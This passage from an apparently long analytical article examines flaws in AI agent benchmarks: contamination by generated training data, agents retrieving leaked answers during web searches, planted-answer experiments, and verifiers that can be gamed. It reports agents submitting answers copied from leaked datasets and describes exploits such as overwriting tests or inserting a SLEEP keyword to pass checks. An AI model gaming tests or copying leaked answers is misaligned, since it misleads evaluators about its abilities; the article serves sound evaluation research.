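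TASTE's tasks are harder to check because they involve a conversation. After some automatic checks, an agent tries each task with a hint: the list of gold calls in shuffled order, with some details missing. The task passes if the agent reaches the right final state. Keren and colleagues tried this check on older tasks that people had already reviewed. It accepted about four in five of the good tasks. It rejected all eight of the bad airline tasks, but its reported precision in retail implies that it accepted two of the nine bad retail tasks.

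Keren and colleagues conclude that any task that passes is almost certainly valid. That holds for a set with few bad tasks, like the one they used. But if half of the newly generated tasks were bad and the check still let through 2 in 17 of those, about 13% of the tasks that passed would be bad. Keren and colleagues also read all 15 tasks in τᶜ-Bench that no agent solved and found no faults, which is some reassurance. However, the check only shows that an agent can reach the expected result. If another result would also satisfy the customer and the airline's rules, the verifier will mark it wrong, and an agent that has been given the expected calls is unlikely to reveal the problem.

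Mistakes also spread further with a generator. A LessWrong post, *Is procedural generation really contamination resistant?*, describes PARAMETR-Bench, which generates both physics data for agents to analyse and the criteria for grading their work. The post points out that a bug in the generator affects every set of criteria it produces. Loopholes spread in the same way. In one task, agents were supposed to read the shape of a particle detector from an image, but Gemini 3.1 Pro worked it out from the other data without opening the image, which the author hadn't anticipated. But fixing one template fixes all its future instances, while SWE-bench's faulty tests need repairing one at a time.

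Solvable tasks can still differ in difficulty. Chen and colleagues generated ten complete sets of exercises, and models' scores varied little between them, so the sets are comparable with each other. It is less certain that they are as easy as the originals. Two students compared 60 rewritten exercises with the originals to see whether the method and difficulty were the same, and at first they disagreed about three. But Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which the researchers had not contaminated, scored 0.72 on the originals and 0.64 on the rewritten exercises. Either the new stories make the exercises slightly harder, or the model had already trained on some of the originals, which have been public for years.

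Difficulty settings may not work as intended either. PARAMETR-Bench has easy, medium and hard levels, with more data and more noise at the higher levels. The two models that attempted all three did worst on hard, as expected, but better on medium than on easy. This may be chance, since each level has only two datasets, or different things may make an analysis hard for a model than for a physicist.

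### A million practice questions

A template with five slots and 50 possible values for each has 50⁵ = 312.5 million possible instances. If a developer trains a model on a million different instances, or 0.32% of the total, a test of 1,000 random instances would contain about three that the model had trained on. If the model remembers those three perfectly and solves half of the others, memory adds 0.0032 × (1 − 0.5), or less than 0.2 percentage points, to its score.

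But the model has carried out the procedure a million times in training. Each value of each slot has come up about 20,000 times, each pair of values from two slots about 400 times, and each combination from three slots about eight times. If that training raises its success rate from 50% to 90%, its score goes up by 40 points, and almost none of that gain comes from remembered answers.

This would be easy to do with KAMI, because Roig's paper prints all 19 templates, including the instructions for building the databases and computing the answers. A developer could run them to make as much training data as it liked.

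Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that BeyondBench guards only against memorizing exact instances. They regard learning a general strategy from similar problems as genuine learning, which is right for a claim such as "this model can solve Sudoku". Angulo and colleagues' definition of contamination implies that for KAMI, too, whether practice on similar tasks is a problem depends on the claim. A company that needs an agent to count orders by region can accept one that has practised exactly that, but success on 19 well-practised procedures is weak evidence that an agent can do other office work.

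The usual way of looking for leaks would miss this kind of practice. PARAMETR-Bench publishes some of its generated data and keeps other data from the same generator private. The plan is to test future models on both sets, and a higher score on the published set would show that it had leaked. This should detect memorized answers if there are enough tasks, although the first comparison has only 16 in each set. But a model that had practised on the generator would do equally well on both sets.

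A direct test would be to train a model on some of a benchmark's templates, then compare its gains on new instances of those templates with its gains on templates it had not trained on. With KAMI, a researcher could train on 14 templates and hold out five. If scores rose on all 19, training would have made the model better at this kind of work in general, whereas a rise on only the 14 would mean it had learned little beyond those procedures.

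### Secret generators and new templates

A benchmark's owner could keep the generator secret, but this is harder than keeping a fixed set of tasks secret because each instance reveals a lot about the others. When a tester runs KAMI on a closed model, the model's developer receives 30 versions of every question in a single pass. Comparing a few of them shows which words change, and the agent's queries show how the database is laid out. The developer might therefore be able to rebuild most of the templates from one set of logs. Outsiders also couldn't check a secret generator for mistakes, just as they can't check SWE-Bench Pro's private tasks.

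Changing the templates regularly would help more, but scores before and after a change may not be comparable. Roig made an easier version of the order-counting question that gives the region column a clearer name, tells the agent to look at the database's structure first, and always asks about orders above 20,000. The average score across all models rose from 19.56 to 29.25 out of 30. Similar changes to the six-part question, plus a note that the answer for a missing company is zero, had mixed effects. In two tests of the July 2025 version of Qwen3 235B, the score fell from 71.7% to 56.2% and from 67.9% to 58.8%. The model had started to capitalize words such as "active" in its queries, so they no longer matched the data. With effects this large, an owner would need to run some older models on both the old and new templates, as SWE-rebench would with its batches.

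Some new templates change the original problem more than others. *AlgoBench* (2026) alters programming problems so that they need a different algorithm, or one with a different running time, and memorizing the original solution isn't enough. This is a bigger change than DyCodeEval's new stories or KAMI's new numbers, which don't affect the solution method. Each of AlgoBench's 598 problems comes with a slow but simple program that checks answers by brute force.

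TASTE is somewhere in between, because it produces combinations of steps that nobody planned but keeps the same tools and company rules. The 50 airline tasks contain 133 different pairs of consecutive calls, and a developer who generated several thousand more tasks could probably cover nearly all of those pairs in training. The code is public, and Keren and colleagues suggest using TASTE to make training data. Agents trained that way would still face unfamiliar sequences in a new τᶜ-Bench, but the sequences would be made of familiar parts. Testing the agents on unfamiliar parts as well would require another company, with tools and rules written after their training ended.

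## Search agents: answers found on the web during the test

KAMI's program generates made-up data for its questions, but a test of web research needs questions about things the web covers. Once someone publishes the questions with their answers, an agent with a search tool may find both during the test, even if its model's training data contained neither.

Such search-time contamination tends to get worse because the web keeps growing after a model's training data is fixed. After a benchmark comes out, researchers quote its questions in papers, people upload copies of the dataset or discuss hard questions on forums, and testers publish traces. The same model can therefore score higher a year later without having improved.

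Dammu (2026), in *Information-Seeking Agents in the Wild*, measured exposure through training and through search separately for five question-answering benchmarks. Because companies don't disclose their training data, Dammu searched a large public collection of web text instead. For search, Dammu entered each question in a search engine and checked the first three pages of results. In SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, 2.6% of items had matches for both question and answer in the collection, and 9.2% had them in the search results. In FreshQA, which includes questions whose answers change over time, the figures were 4.2% in the collection and 1.8% in the search results.

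One question in HotpotQA, a benchmark that requires combining facts from different articles, asks which Hells Angel stabbed someone at a 1969 rock concert. An agent is supposed to identify the concert and then the man, but a research paper on the web includes the question with its answer, Alan Passaro, so the agent can find the answer with a single search. Dammu counted 582 matching documents for HotpotQA on the main leaking sites, and 157 of them were on three sites that host research papers.

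But not every match is a leak. Dammu's example of training exposure is an encyclopedia article on the Anglo-Zanzibar War, which answers a FreshQA question about the shortest war in history. The answer is ordinary knowledge, and an agent that found the article during a test would be using search as intended.

### Blocking the source

Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) named the problem in *Search-Time Data Contamination*. Their definition covers only clues from the evaluation set itself, so the encyclopedia article doesn't count. They tested three Perplexity search agents on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), with 2,500 difficult questions written by experts; SimpleQA, with 4,326 short factual questions; and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

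The researchers counted a question as contaminated if the agent retrieved a page from Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets, and the page's address contained the benchmark's name. This happened on about 3.4% of HLE questions, 1% of SimpleQA questions and 2% to 4% of GPQA attempts. In one HLE run, the agent Sonar Deep Research worked out its own answer, then found the official one in someone's copy of the dataset and submitted the official one instead.

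On HLE, Sonar Deep Research was about 20 points more accurate on the contaminated questions than on the others. On GPQA, the agents did no better on contaminated questions, and sometimes slightly worse. Neither comparison measures the leak's effect well, because the two groups of questions may differ in difficulty. For example, an agent may search longer when a question is hard, which makes it more likely to find a copy of the benchmark.

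Han and colleagues therefore ran the contaminated questions again with Hugging Face blocked. Accuracy on them fell by about 15%, and Sonar Deep Research now showed a visible effect on GPQA too. This is much better evidence because the questions were the same both times. If the 15% means percentage points, the leak added about 0.034 × 15 = 0.5 points to an overall HLE score. That is small, but OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini were only 2.2 points apart on that benchmark.

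Hugging Face was probably not the only source of answers. When Han and colleagues limited the search to pages dated before each benchmark's release, scores on HLE and SimpleQA were lower than with unrestricted search but still well above those without search. Some of the newer pages that had helped may have quoted the benchmark, while others may have just explained the subject well. The filter was also imperfect because some pages have no date.

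The leak rate depends heavily on the search tool. Han and colleagues also tried agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, possibly because their tools couldn't read the site's dataset previews.

### Finding an answer without needing it

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, looked beyond Hugging Face. Deep research agents search repeatedly, read what they find and write an answer with sources. The study used six medical benchmarks and distinguished three levels of leakage:

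- a search result whose address suggests test material
- a page that contains the question or its source passage but not the answer
- a page that contains both the question and the answer.

A judge model identified cases at the third level. People who checked the cases it flagged on one benchmark, MedQA, agreed with about 95% of them. The table shows the results for the main agent, Tongyi Deep Research. The last column, calculated from the published counts, shows the score excluding questions whose answers the agent had found.

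| Benchmark | Questions | Question and answer found | Score | Score on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 24.3% | 87.3% | about 85% |
| MMLU (medical) | 544 | 7.7% | 94.9% | 94.6% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 3.0% | 76.2% | 75.8% |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 2.7% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| HLE (biology and chemistry) | 149 | 2.0% | 24.8% | 23.3% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 0.9% | 40.6% | 40.3% |

Wang and colleagues report that leakage inflated scores by up to 4%, with the largest increase on the HLE questions. That figure appears to be the difference between the overall HLE score of 24.8% and the 20.8% on questions with no suspicious search results. But the list of suspicious addresses included every GitHub page and any address containing the word "test" or "question", so many of the flagged results were probably harmless. The agent found the question and answer together for only three of the 149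 questions, which could have raised its score by at most 2 points.

The effect on MedMCQA, about 2.5 points, is based on far more questions, but it is still only an estimate because the leaked questions may have been easier or harder than the rest. For 115 MedMCQA questions, the agent found the text but no answer, and it got only 62% of them right. Finding the text is unlikely to have made the agent worse, so these were probably hard questions that took a lot of searching, which suggests that difficulty matters.

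An agent can have a high leak rate without gaining much from it. Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of the first 100 MedQA questions. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without, so the leaked answers can't have helped much. A weaker agent with the same leak rate could have gained far more.

### AcquaBench: a right answer, a wrong answer and no answer

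A researcher can test whether an agent's success depends on a leaked answer by planting one. *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (Luo and Peng, 2026) introduced AcquaBench, which gives an agent the same HotpotQA question under three conditions. In the clean run, the agent searches a small collection of Wikipedia paragraphs that comes with the question. In the GOLD run, one of those paragraphs also contains a planted sentence stating the correct answer. In the SHAM run, the same paragraph contains the same sentence, but with an incorrect answer of the same type and similar length.

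One question was who wrote the screenplay for Alain Resnais's second film. In the clean run, the agent incorrectly named Resnais and two other people. When a name was planted, the agent gave that name, whether it was the correct one, Alain Robbe-Grillet, or an incorrect one.

Comparing only the clean and GOLD runs can't show that an agent used the planted answer, because an extra sentence might also help it solve the problem in the ordinary way, perhaps by drawing attention to a useful document or prompting another search. The SHAM run offers the same possible help without the correct answer. If the score rises as much in the SHAM run as in the GOLD run, the agent didn't need the answer. If it rises only in the GOLD run, the improvement depended on the answer being correct.

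A smaller check with Llama 3.1 8B shows the difference the SHAM run makes. The model failed 80 questions in the clean run. It got 35 of these right with the correct answer planted, but it also got 11 right in the SHAM run, with an incorrect answer planted, and it can't have copied those 11 from the planted sentence. Without the SHAM run, a tester might have attributed all 35 to the leak.

The main experiment used 135 questions and four ways of presenting the documents to the agent, such as search results or messages from another agent. That gave 540 runs per model in each condition.

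| Model | Clean | Correct answer planted (GOLD) | Incorrect answer planted (SHAM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.0% | 70.9% | 45.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 67.0% | 83.9% | 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 72.0% | 83.3% | 64.3% |

All three models scored 19 to 26 points higher with the correct answer than with the incorrect one. That gap overstates how much a leak would add to a score, because the incorrect answer also lowered scores. Llama's 26-point gap consists of an 18-point gain over the clean run with the correct answer and an 8-point loss with the incorrect one. The gain over the clean run is the better measure of inflation, and the SHAM run shows that this gain depended on the answer being correct.

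The planted answers also hid a difference between models. Qwen2.5 32B scored 5 points higher than the 14B model in the clean run but 0.6 points lower in the GOLD run, and that 0.6-point gap is well within the margin of error. The weaker model gained more from the planted answers, as with leaks in training data.

Luo and Peng then divided the planted information between two documents, so that neither answered the question alone. The two models they tested still scored 12 and 15 points higher with the correct information. But an automatic check for a single document containing both the question and the model's answer no longer worked. On the original version, it had distinguished clean successes from runs that gained from the planted answer with an AUC of at least 0.93. On the divided version, its AUC fell to 0.38 and 0.14, both below the 0.5 expected from guessing. A reviewer who reads documents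 one at a time could also miss an answer divided this way.

AcquaBench doesn't measure how often agents find leaked answers on the real web. The models are old and small, and every GOLD run contains the answer, whereas Wang and colleagues found leaked answers for 1% to 24% of questions. The planted sentence also looks like an ordinary encyclopedia fact, which a search agent should use. The experiment can show that a score depends on a supplied answer, but whether using that answer was legitimate depends on the benchmark's rules.

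### Preventing leaks and keeping the test realistic

Canary strings are meant for training data and don't stop a search tool from returning a page, so testers have to restrict what the agent can read, or let it search freely and correct the score afterwards.

| Defence | What the test loses | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked sites | Useful pages on those sites | Copies exist elsewhere |
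| Frozen copy of the web | Recent pages and live services | The copy already contains leaked answers |
| Closed document collection | Much of the work of finding and judging sources | The questions came from those documents |
| Review of traces | Nothing during the run | Reviewers miss leaks or can't get full traces |
| Rescoring | Nothing during the run | The correction is too harsh or incomplete |

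Blocking a site does little harm when the site exists mainly to distribute the benchmark. In Dammu's audit, most of the SQuAD matches came from the benchmark's own website, which an agent has no other reason to visit. But the next largest source was Wikipedia, and blocking it would also remove the source of the facts the agent is asked to find.

Filtering by date seems less restrictive, because it removes only newer pages. Researchers often use it to test forecasting, by asking an agent to predict a past event using only pages from before it. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* that search engines' date filters are not good enough for this. They recommend stronger safeguards or frozen, dated copies of the web.

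A frozen copy also gives every agent the same pages, so scores from this year and next year are comparable. The copy should be older than the benchmark's release to keep out pages that quote the benchmark, so it can't test whether an agent finds current information. Testers can preserve more of the experience of using the web by running their own websites. WebArena does this with an online shop, a content-management system and other applications where agents can click through pages and complete tasks. This tests website use well, but it leaves out the search through millions of unfamiliar pages that makes open-ended research difficult.

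Closed collections are easier to control, but agents can still find leaked answers in them. The agent Valyu Deep Research, which appears to search selected sources such as the medical database PubMed, found no leaked answers to the 100 MedQA questions. Wang and colleagues then gave it 100 questions from PubMedQA, a benchmark made from PubMed articles, and counted leaks on 65, though their main text gives the rate as 78%. Some of these may be fair uses of evidence, since PubMedQA is meant to test whether a model can answer a question from the matching abstract. They would be leaks if the agent were claimed to have reached the answer from other evidence.

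Reviewing traces lets the agent use the live web. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that, for HLE, Anthropic blocked a list of sites in both the search tool and the page reader, then had another model review every trace for sources that discussed the benchmark. People checked the flagged traces, and Anthropic marked confirmed cases as wrong. An improved check later found three more cases, which lowered the score from 53.1% to 53.0%.

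The cost of such a review is moderate. Wang and colleagues spent $221 on their judge model, compared with $384 on running Tongyi Deep Research. But outsiders often can't review commercial agents this way because the companies provide only a final report and a list of pages. Companies that publish search scores could help by also releasing the queries and retrieved pages, after removing the benchmark's questions and answers to avoid another leak.

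Marking every contaminated answer as wrong is simple but can understate the score, because the agent might have succeeded without the leak. Anthropic tested this on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that require extensive web searching. In a run with several copies of Opus 4.6 working together, the improved check flagged 11 questions. Anthropic reran those questions with the leaking pages blocked, and the agents still got eight right. The score fell from 86.8% to 86.6%, whereas marking all 11 wrong would have lowered it to 85.9%. In the same test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still got five of its 11 flagged questions right.

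Rerunning is therefore the fairer correction, provided the tester has found and blocked every page that leaked the answer. It takes more work than changing a grade, but only the flagged questions need to be rerun, and the agent can still use the rest of the web.

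## The Agentic Benchmark Checklist and later principles for agent evaluation

Even if no answers leak, a score can mislead because some tasks are impossible or the verifier accepts bad work. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) collects such problems in the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. The checklist draws on 17 widely used benchmarks, earlier reports of faults, and the researchers' experience of building benchmarks. They applied it to ten popular benchmarks and found shortcomings in all ten.

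Later papers add advice about which tasks to choose, who should write them and what to measure besides success. Most of this advice is sensible, though some parts conflict. None of these papers tests whether following the advice makes scores better at predicting how agents perform in real use.

### Skill, success and a passing grade

Zhu and colleagues want two equivalences to hold:

agent has the skill ⇔ agent completes the task ⇔ verifier passes the run

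Task validity is the equivalence on the left. An agent should be able to complete the task if and only if it has the skill that the benchmark claims to test. A shortcut breaks this in one direction and an impossible task breaks it in the other. The checklist therefore asks benchmark builders to

- state which versions of the tools the agent should use
- stop the evaluation if an outside service fails
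- clear all leftover data before each new task
- keep the agent away from the answers
- freeze the environment when they release the benchmark
- write a program that solves each task, to show that a solution exists
- look into odd results in trial runs.

Seemingly easy tasks that an agent keeps failing may be impossible, and an agent may have found a shortcut if it succeeds only on hard tasks. KernelBench, which tests how well agents write fast code for graphics chips, left correct answers in the chip's memory, where an agent's code could read them.

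Outcome validity means that a run passes if and only if the agent completed the task. The checks depend on how the verifier works. If it searches the agent's reply for the right answer, it should accept other wordings of that answer, but reject a reply that negates it or lists every possible answer. If it runs tests, people should have reviewed them, and they should give the same result every time. If it compares the final state of a database or website with a reference, it should allow every acceptable final state and also check that the agent didn't change anything it should have left alone.

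The rest of the checklist covers reporting. Builders should release the data and harness, guard against contamination, say which skill they claim to measure, estimate how much any known flaws affect the scores, and give the statistical uncertainty.

Under the two definitions, an agent either has a skill or lacks it. Agents often succeed at a task on some runs and fail on others, so no task can meet the definitions exactly. The definitions are more useful for finding faults in a benchmark than as a standard to meet.

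### Faults in ten benchmarks

Seven of the ten benchmarks had problems with task validity, seven had problems with outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. Eight were published with no acknowledgement of weaknesses in their design. Zhu and colleagues chose the benchmarks partly for their popularity, so these shares may not hold for agent benchmarks in general. The counts also don't measure severity, and some faults matter much more than others.

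| Benchmark | Fault | Effect that Zhu and colleagues report |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | An agent that does nothing passes the tasks that are meant to be impossible | It passes 38% of tasks |
| SWE-Lancer | Agents can overwrite the tests | An agent could score 100% without solving anything |
| KernelBench | Random test inputs vary in value but not in shape or memory layout | Correctness is overstated by 31 points |
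| WebArena | The verifier ignores irrelevant extra text and accepts some empty replies | Scores are overstated by 1.4% to 5.2% |
| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | Websites changed after release and broke 13 of 46 tasks | One agent's score is understated by 28 points |

In τ-bench, agents serve simulated customers, some of whom ask for things the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent is supposed to refuse and leave the database unchanged. An agent that returns nothing also leaves the database unchanged, so it passes these tasks. Such an agent scored 38%, higher than the 35% scored by an agent built on GPT-4o.

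An agent with no skill scored 38%, but that doesn't mean real agents' scores were 38 points too high, because an agent that looked up the ticket, read the rules and refused passed legitimately. The OSWorld figure is also an extreme case. The 13 affected tasks are 28% of the 46, so the agent's score could be 28 points too low only if it would have solved all 13 on the unchanged websites.

Zhu and colleagues describe the do-nothing problem as a failure of task validity in one place and list it under the outcome checks in another. Either label works, because a builder could fix the problem by changing the task to require the agent to explain its refusal, or by changing the verifier to check the reply.

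Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit real security flaws in web applications. One kind of attack adds a SLEEP command to a database query, so that the database pauses if the attacker's guess about its contents is right. The verifier looked for the word SLEEP in the database's log, but the word can appear there without the command running. Agents could pass by putting it anywhere in a query, which overstated performance by 32.5 points. This is apparently the source of the 33% reduction reported in the paper's abstract. In another attack, the agent has to make the web application contact a forbidden server. Agents passed this so consistently in trial runs that Zhu and colleagues became suspicious and found that an agent could contact the server itself. Preventing this lowered success rates by 10%.

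### Four positions on what to build

A benchmark could pass every item on the checklist and still test something nobody needs. In *How to Create a Benchmark*, published in December, Steunebrink (2026) argues that tasks should have real business or industrial value, that domain experts should write or specify them, that their difficulty should suit the best current models, and that the results should help diagnose failures instead of giving only a mean.

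*GoldiBench* (2026), a study of image-editing agents, provides some evidence for the position on value. It sorted existing tasks by whether the instructions name the tool to use, then looked at the results of 94 agents in GIMP, a free image editor. The agents succeeded on 85% of tasks that only required operating the program, but on 39% of edits where the instructions named no tool. The two groups of tasks differ in other ways too. But a customer who wants a photo to look warmer seldom knows which menu to open, so a benchmark made up of explicit instructions would overstate how useful these agents are to that customer.

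Steunebrink's example of expert authorship is *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), in which engineers write tasks about codebases they already know. Its graders consider whether a maintainer would merge the agent's change, so scope, test quality and maintainability count as well as passing tests. The engineers may make a task hard by requiring work across several modules or by relying on conventions that an agent can discover in the code, but not by withholding information, which was a common fault in SWE-bench Verified.

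Having experts write tasks is expensive, but tasks written without them can be flawed. *Benchmark Factory* (2026) had agents build benchmarks from existing code changes. When three engineers reviewed a random 30 of about 600 tasks, they rated 15 good, 9 acceptable and 6 poor. Four of the six poor tasks were unclear or left out necessary details. However, SWE-bench's faulty tests came from the projects' own developers, who are experts, so knowing the subject isn't enough. A task's author also has to think about how someone else might solve it.

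A task that every model solves, or that every model fails, can't show which model is better. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a set of engineering design tasks, rejected any task on which a leading agent, averaged over three attempts, closed at least two-thirds of the gap between the starting design's score and the best achievable score. About 400 tasks passed the automatic checks, and 26 remained after review for difficulty, grading and resistance to exploits. The paper warns that its results don't describe typical engineering work, and that filtering by difficulty can bias comparisons against the models used to choose the tasks.

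That bias can be large. Suppose two equally good models each solve 200 of 400 candidate tasks, and 150 of those tasks are solved by both. If the builder drops every task model A solved, model A scores 0% on the remaining 200 and model B scores 25%. Filtering with several models reduces the bias, but a model from a company that took no part still has an advantage.

The case for diagnostic output is the strongest of the four. Zhu and colleagues cite a finding that 24% of the top 50 positions on SWE-bench Verified's leaderboard were wrong because its tests had passed incorrect patches. Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, found that the scores of neighbouring agents in the top ten differ by less than the tests' errors. Correcting those errors changed the order of neighbouring agents no more than deleting a random sixth of each agent's passes would, so their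 positions meant little even before anyone corrected the tests.

Hu blames the practice of reducing each run to pass or fail. In ALE-Bench, a set of programming-contest problems, the top ten agents have different contest scores but tie if the verifier only records whether they beat the median human. Hu recommends a graded score, kept within fixed limits and based on the logarithm of the ratio between the agent's result and a reference. Each doubling of a program's speed within those limits would then earn the same credit. This works when a task produces a quantity such as speed, but it helps less with the Django username bug, where the code either rejects a trailing line break or doesn't.

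### Judging how the agent got there

Xuan and colleagues want evaluators to judge the whole trace. They describe an evaluation as a function *E*: *X* → *Y*, where *X* is the evidence the evaluator accepts and *Y* is the set of possible judgments. Adding the trace to *X* doesn't change the score if *E* still depends only on the final state. Besides task success, they list three groups of things *E* could measure: the quality and efficiency of the process, recovery from mistakes and disruptions, and safe or cooperative behaviour. Benchmark developers should state which of these they measure, because that determines what the scores can show.

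This goes further than outcome validity. Suppose two agents both cancel the right booking, but one of them opens other customers' records along the way. A verifier that checks the booking passes both, which is correct if the task was only to cancel the booking. The builder could add a rule against opening other records, and the checklist would then cover the difference, but a review of traces can also find problems that nobody thought of in advance.

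Scoring the process can also be unfair, because an agent may solve the problem in a way the builder didn't expect and lose points under a verifier that rewards particular steps. Penalizing harmful actions, such as deleting a file, is safer than requiring a particular order of steps. Xuan and colleagues would still use simpler, non-interactive tests where interaction isn't part of the skill.

### Where the advice conflicts

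All of these authors agree that a single success rate is not enough. The more practical papers also share some ways of checking a verifier, such as giving it work whose correct grade is already known. Zhu and colleagues recommend using a program that solves each task, and Steunebrink recommends control submissions. *OWE-Bench* confirms that missing or invalid work gets the lowest score and that the untouched starting design gets its expected score. Testing τ-bench with a do-nothing submission would have taken almost no effort and exposed its fault.

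Zhu and colleagues ask builders to release their data and also to prevent contamination, two goals that conflict. Ghosh (2026), in *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation*, a guide from the AI company Hugging Face, points out that private methods, code and data are harder for others to scrutinize or build on. OpenAI could carry out its two audits only because the tasks were public, which also meant they could leak into training data. Builders can at least publish the harness and the grading method while keeping the tasks private, because knowing how a verifier compares databases doesn't reveal the answers.

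Realism conflicts with repeatability, a conflict that Steunebrink calls the time-invariance trade-off. Live websites are realistic, but they broke more than a quarter of OSWorld's Chrome tasks. The checklist favours freezing websites, which has the same strengths and limits as using a frozen copy of the web to test search agents. A company that wants to know whether an agent can use today's websites also needs a live test.

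Freezing at release doesn't catch everything. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, re-examined Terminal-Bench 2.0, whose 89 tasks had gone through review by people and language models, and attempts to exploit them, before release. Within months, users had filed more than 50 reports of faults. Buchanan and colleagues found 28 tasks that needed repair. In 16, the instructions and the verifier disagreed. In 12, something outside the task had changed, such as a software package or a website, and in 8 the memory, time or other resources were too tight. (Some tasks had more than one fault.)

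Their method combines users' reports, old traces and audits by AI agents, and people approve every repair. Measured against the final list of 28 tasks that needed repair, the AI audit had a recall of 71.4% and a precision of 57.1%. Those figures are consistent with an audit that flagged 35 tasks, 20 of which needed repair, which would mean it missed 8 faulty tasks and raised 15 false alarms. The audit can help people decide which tasks to check, but it can't replace their review.

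When the instructions and the verifier disagree, a builder can change either one, and the checklist doesn't specify which. The Chinese AI company Z.ai had already released a corrected version of the benchmark that mostly added the missing requirements to the instructions, as SWE-Bench Pro does with function names. In their repairs, Buchanan and colleagues more often changed the verifier to accept any correct solution, because the added instructions can give away part of the answer. Changing the verifier is better when feasible, but some requirements are legitimate and the agent needs to know about them. For example, one task's verifier required the agent to leave a database file unchanged, and there Buchanan and colleagues changed the instructions too.

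### Undisclosed settings and the 30-point harness gap

Readers can allow for such choices only if they know about them. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) begins with two reports that gave the same model SWE-bench Verified scores about ten points apart. After an afternoon of reading, Moghadasi and Ghaderi could not tell which score to trust. The scores came from different harnesses, and the official harness had changed in the meantime.

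Moghadasi and Ghaderi then audited twelve well-known benchmark papers, eight about agents and four about static tests such as multiple-choice questions. They gave each paper 0, 0.5 or 1 for how fully it disclosed

- the benchmark's version, task subset and grader
- the harness, including its tools, limits and environment
- the model's settings and the date of the run
- the cost
- the reasons for failures, with counts.

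The agent papers averaged 0.38 and the static ones 0.66. None of the eight agent papers reported the cost of running the models. None fully identified the packaged software environment either. That would require a hash of its contents, because its name can later refer to something else. If all five items counted for every agent paper, the zero for cost means the other four items averaged about 0.48.

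This is a small pilot study with one auditor, who couldn't open the full text of two of the agent papers and relied on their abstracts and code repositories. Some scores were judgment calls. For example, the original SWE-bench paper got 0 for its harness, although it tested models with a plain prompt and had no agent harness to describe. The comparison with static tests may not be entirely fair, because the auditor could leave out items that didn't apply. But the costs and environments are clearly missing, and a second auditor would probably agree.

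Terminal-Bench results show how much an undisclosed harness can affect scores. *Hugging Face가 공개한 에이전트 평가를 위한 구축 가이드* (2026), a Korean summary of the Hugging Face guide, reports that switching harnesses lowered an OpenAI model's accuracy by up to 29.9 points. The finding comes from Buchanan and colleagues, who ran OpenAI's models on the repaired benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.1, in both OpenAI's own harness, Codex, and the benchmark's standard harness, Terminus-2. They report that GPT-5.4 mini scored about 30 points lower in Terminus-2 than in Codex, and the larger GPT-5.4 about 20 points lower.

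Buchanan and colleagues then raised the time limits to as much as 32 times the original. The gap closed for GPT-5.4 and shrank to 5 points for GPT-5.4 mini. Most of the gap was therefore due to speed, because the models could do the work in Terminus-2 but often ran out of time. More than half of all failed runs on the benchmark ended at the time limit, with the share ranging from 18% in Google's harness to 68% in Anthropic's.

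Whether the lower score is unfair depends on how it will be used. Most of the gap matters to someone waiting at a keyboard but not to someone who leaves an agent running overnight. Both need to know the time limit to use the score. Buchanan and colleagues recommend that builders allow at least 1.5 times the time the reference solution needs, then test how much the results change with more time.

Leaderboards show similar gaps. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, compared Terminal-Bench 2.0 entries that used the same model:

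| Model | Lowest-scoring harness | Highest-scoring harness | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 64.7% | 78.4% | 13.7 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.0% | 76.4% | 18.4 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.4% | 80.2% | 20.8 points |

Official entries are not allowed to change the time limits, so speed may also explain some of these gaps. Each gap is between the best and worst of several entries, and developers may have tuned the best harnesses to this benchmark. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) uses a cleaner design, running the same model on the same tasks in two harnesses and counting how many results change between runs. Repeating a run with nothing changed shows how many results would have changed anyway.

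The tools inside the harness can be faulty too. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) checked the tools in AgentDojo, a benchmark of whether agents resist malicious instructions hidden in the data they read. Of the 25 tools that change stored data, at least 5 behaved differently from their descriptions. An agent that relies on such a description can fail because the description is wrong. The paper advises builders to have verifiers check the stored data directly, because a tool's "success" message may be wrong.

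### Judge models

Builders who want tasks to have real value are more likely to use judge models, because code that can check a database can't check whether a consultant's report gives good advice. They write a rubric (a list of grading criteria) and have a language model apply it.

Judge models make mistakes that a simple program wouldn't. In *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, a blog post about the checklist, co-creator Daniel Kang writes that WebArena's judge gets problems as simple as "45 + 8 ≠ 63" wrong. Judges of images can also be too lenient. PSBench tests whether agents can use Photoshop, and agents working without layers solved none of its hard tasks. When *GoldiBench* gave those tasks to an image-editing model that never opens Photoshop, PSBench's judge passed 86% to 96% of the model's results. Even if all those pictures were good, passing them breaks task validity, because the model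 lacks the skill PSBench is meant to test.

In the *Benchmark Factory* review, the engineers also checked 58 of the grader's verdicts and rated 40 correct, 13 arguable and 5 wrong. All five wrong verdicts failed an agent on a task whose description left out details from the original code change. As with SWE-bench's tests, the grader had a reference solution while the agent had an incomplete request. A complete task description would have helped, but a better grader model might not have helped much.

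A small error rate can distort a comparison if the errors favour one side. Suppose that a judge passes a share *a* of good runs and a share *b* of bad ones, and that the agent's true success rate is *p*. The measured score is

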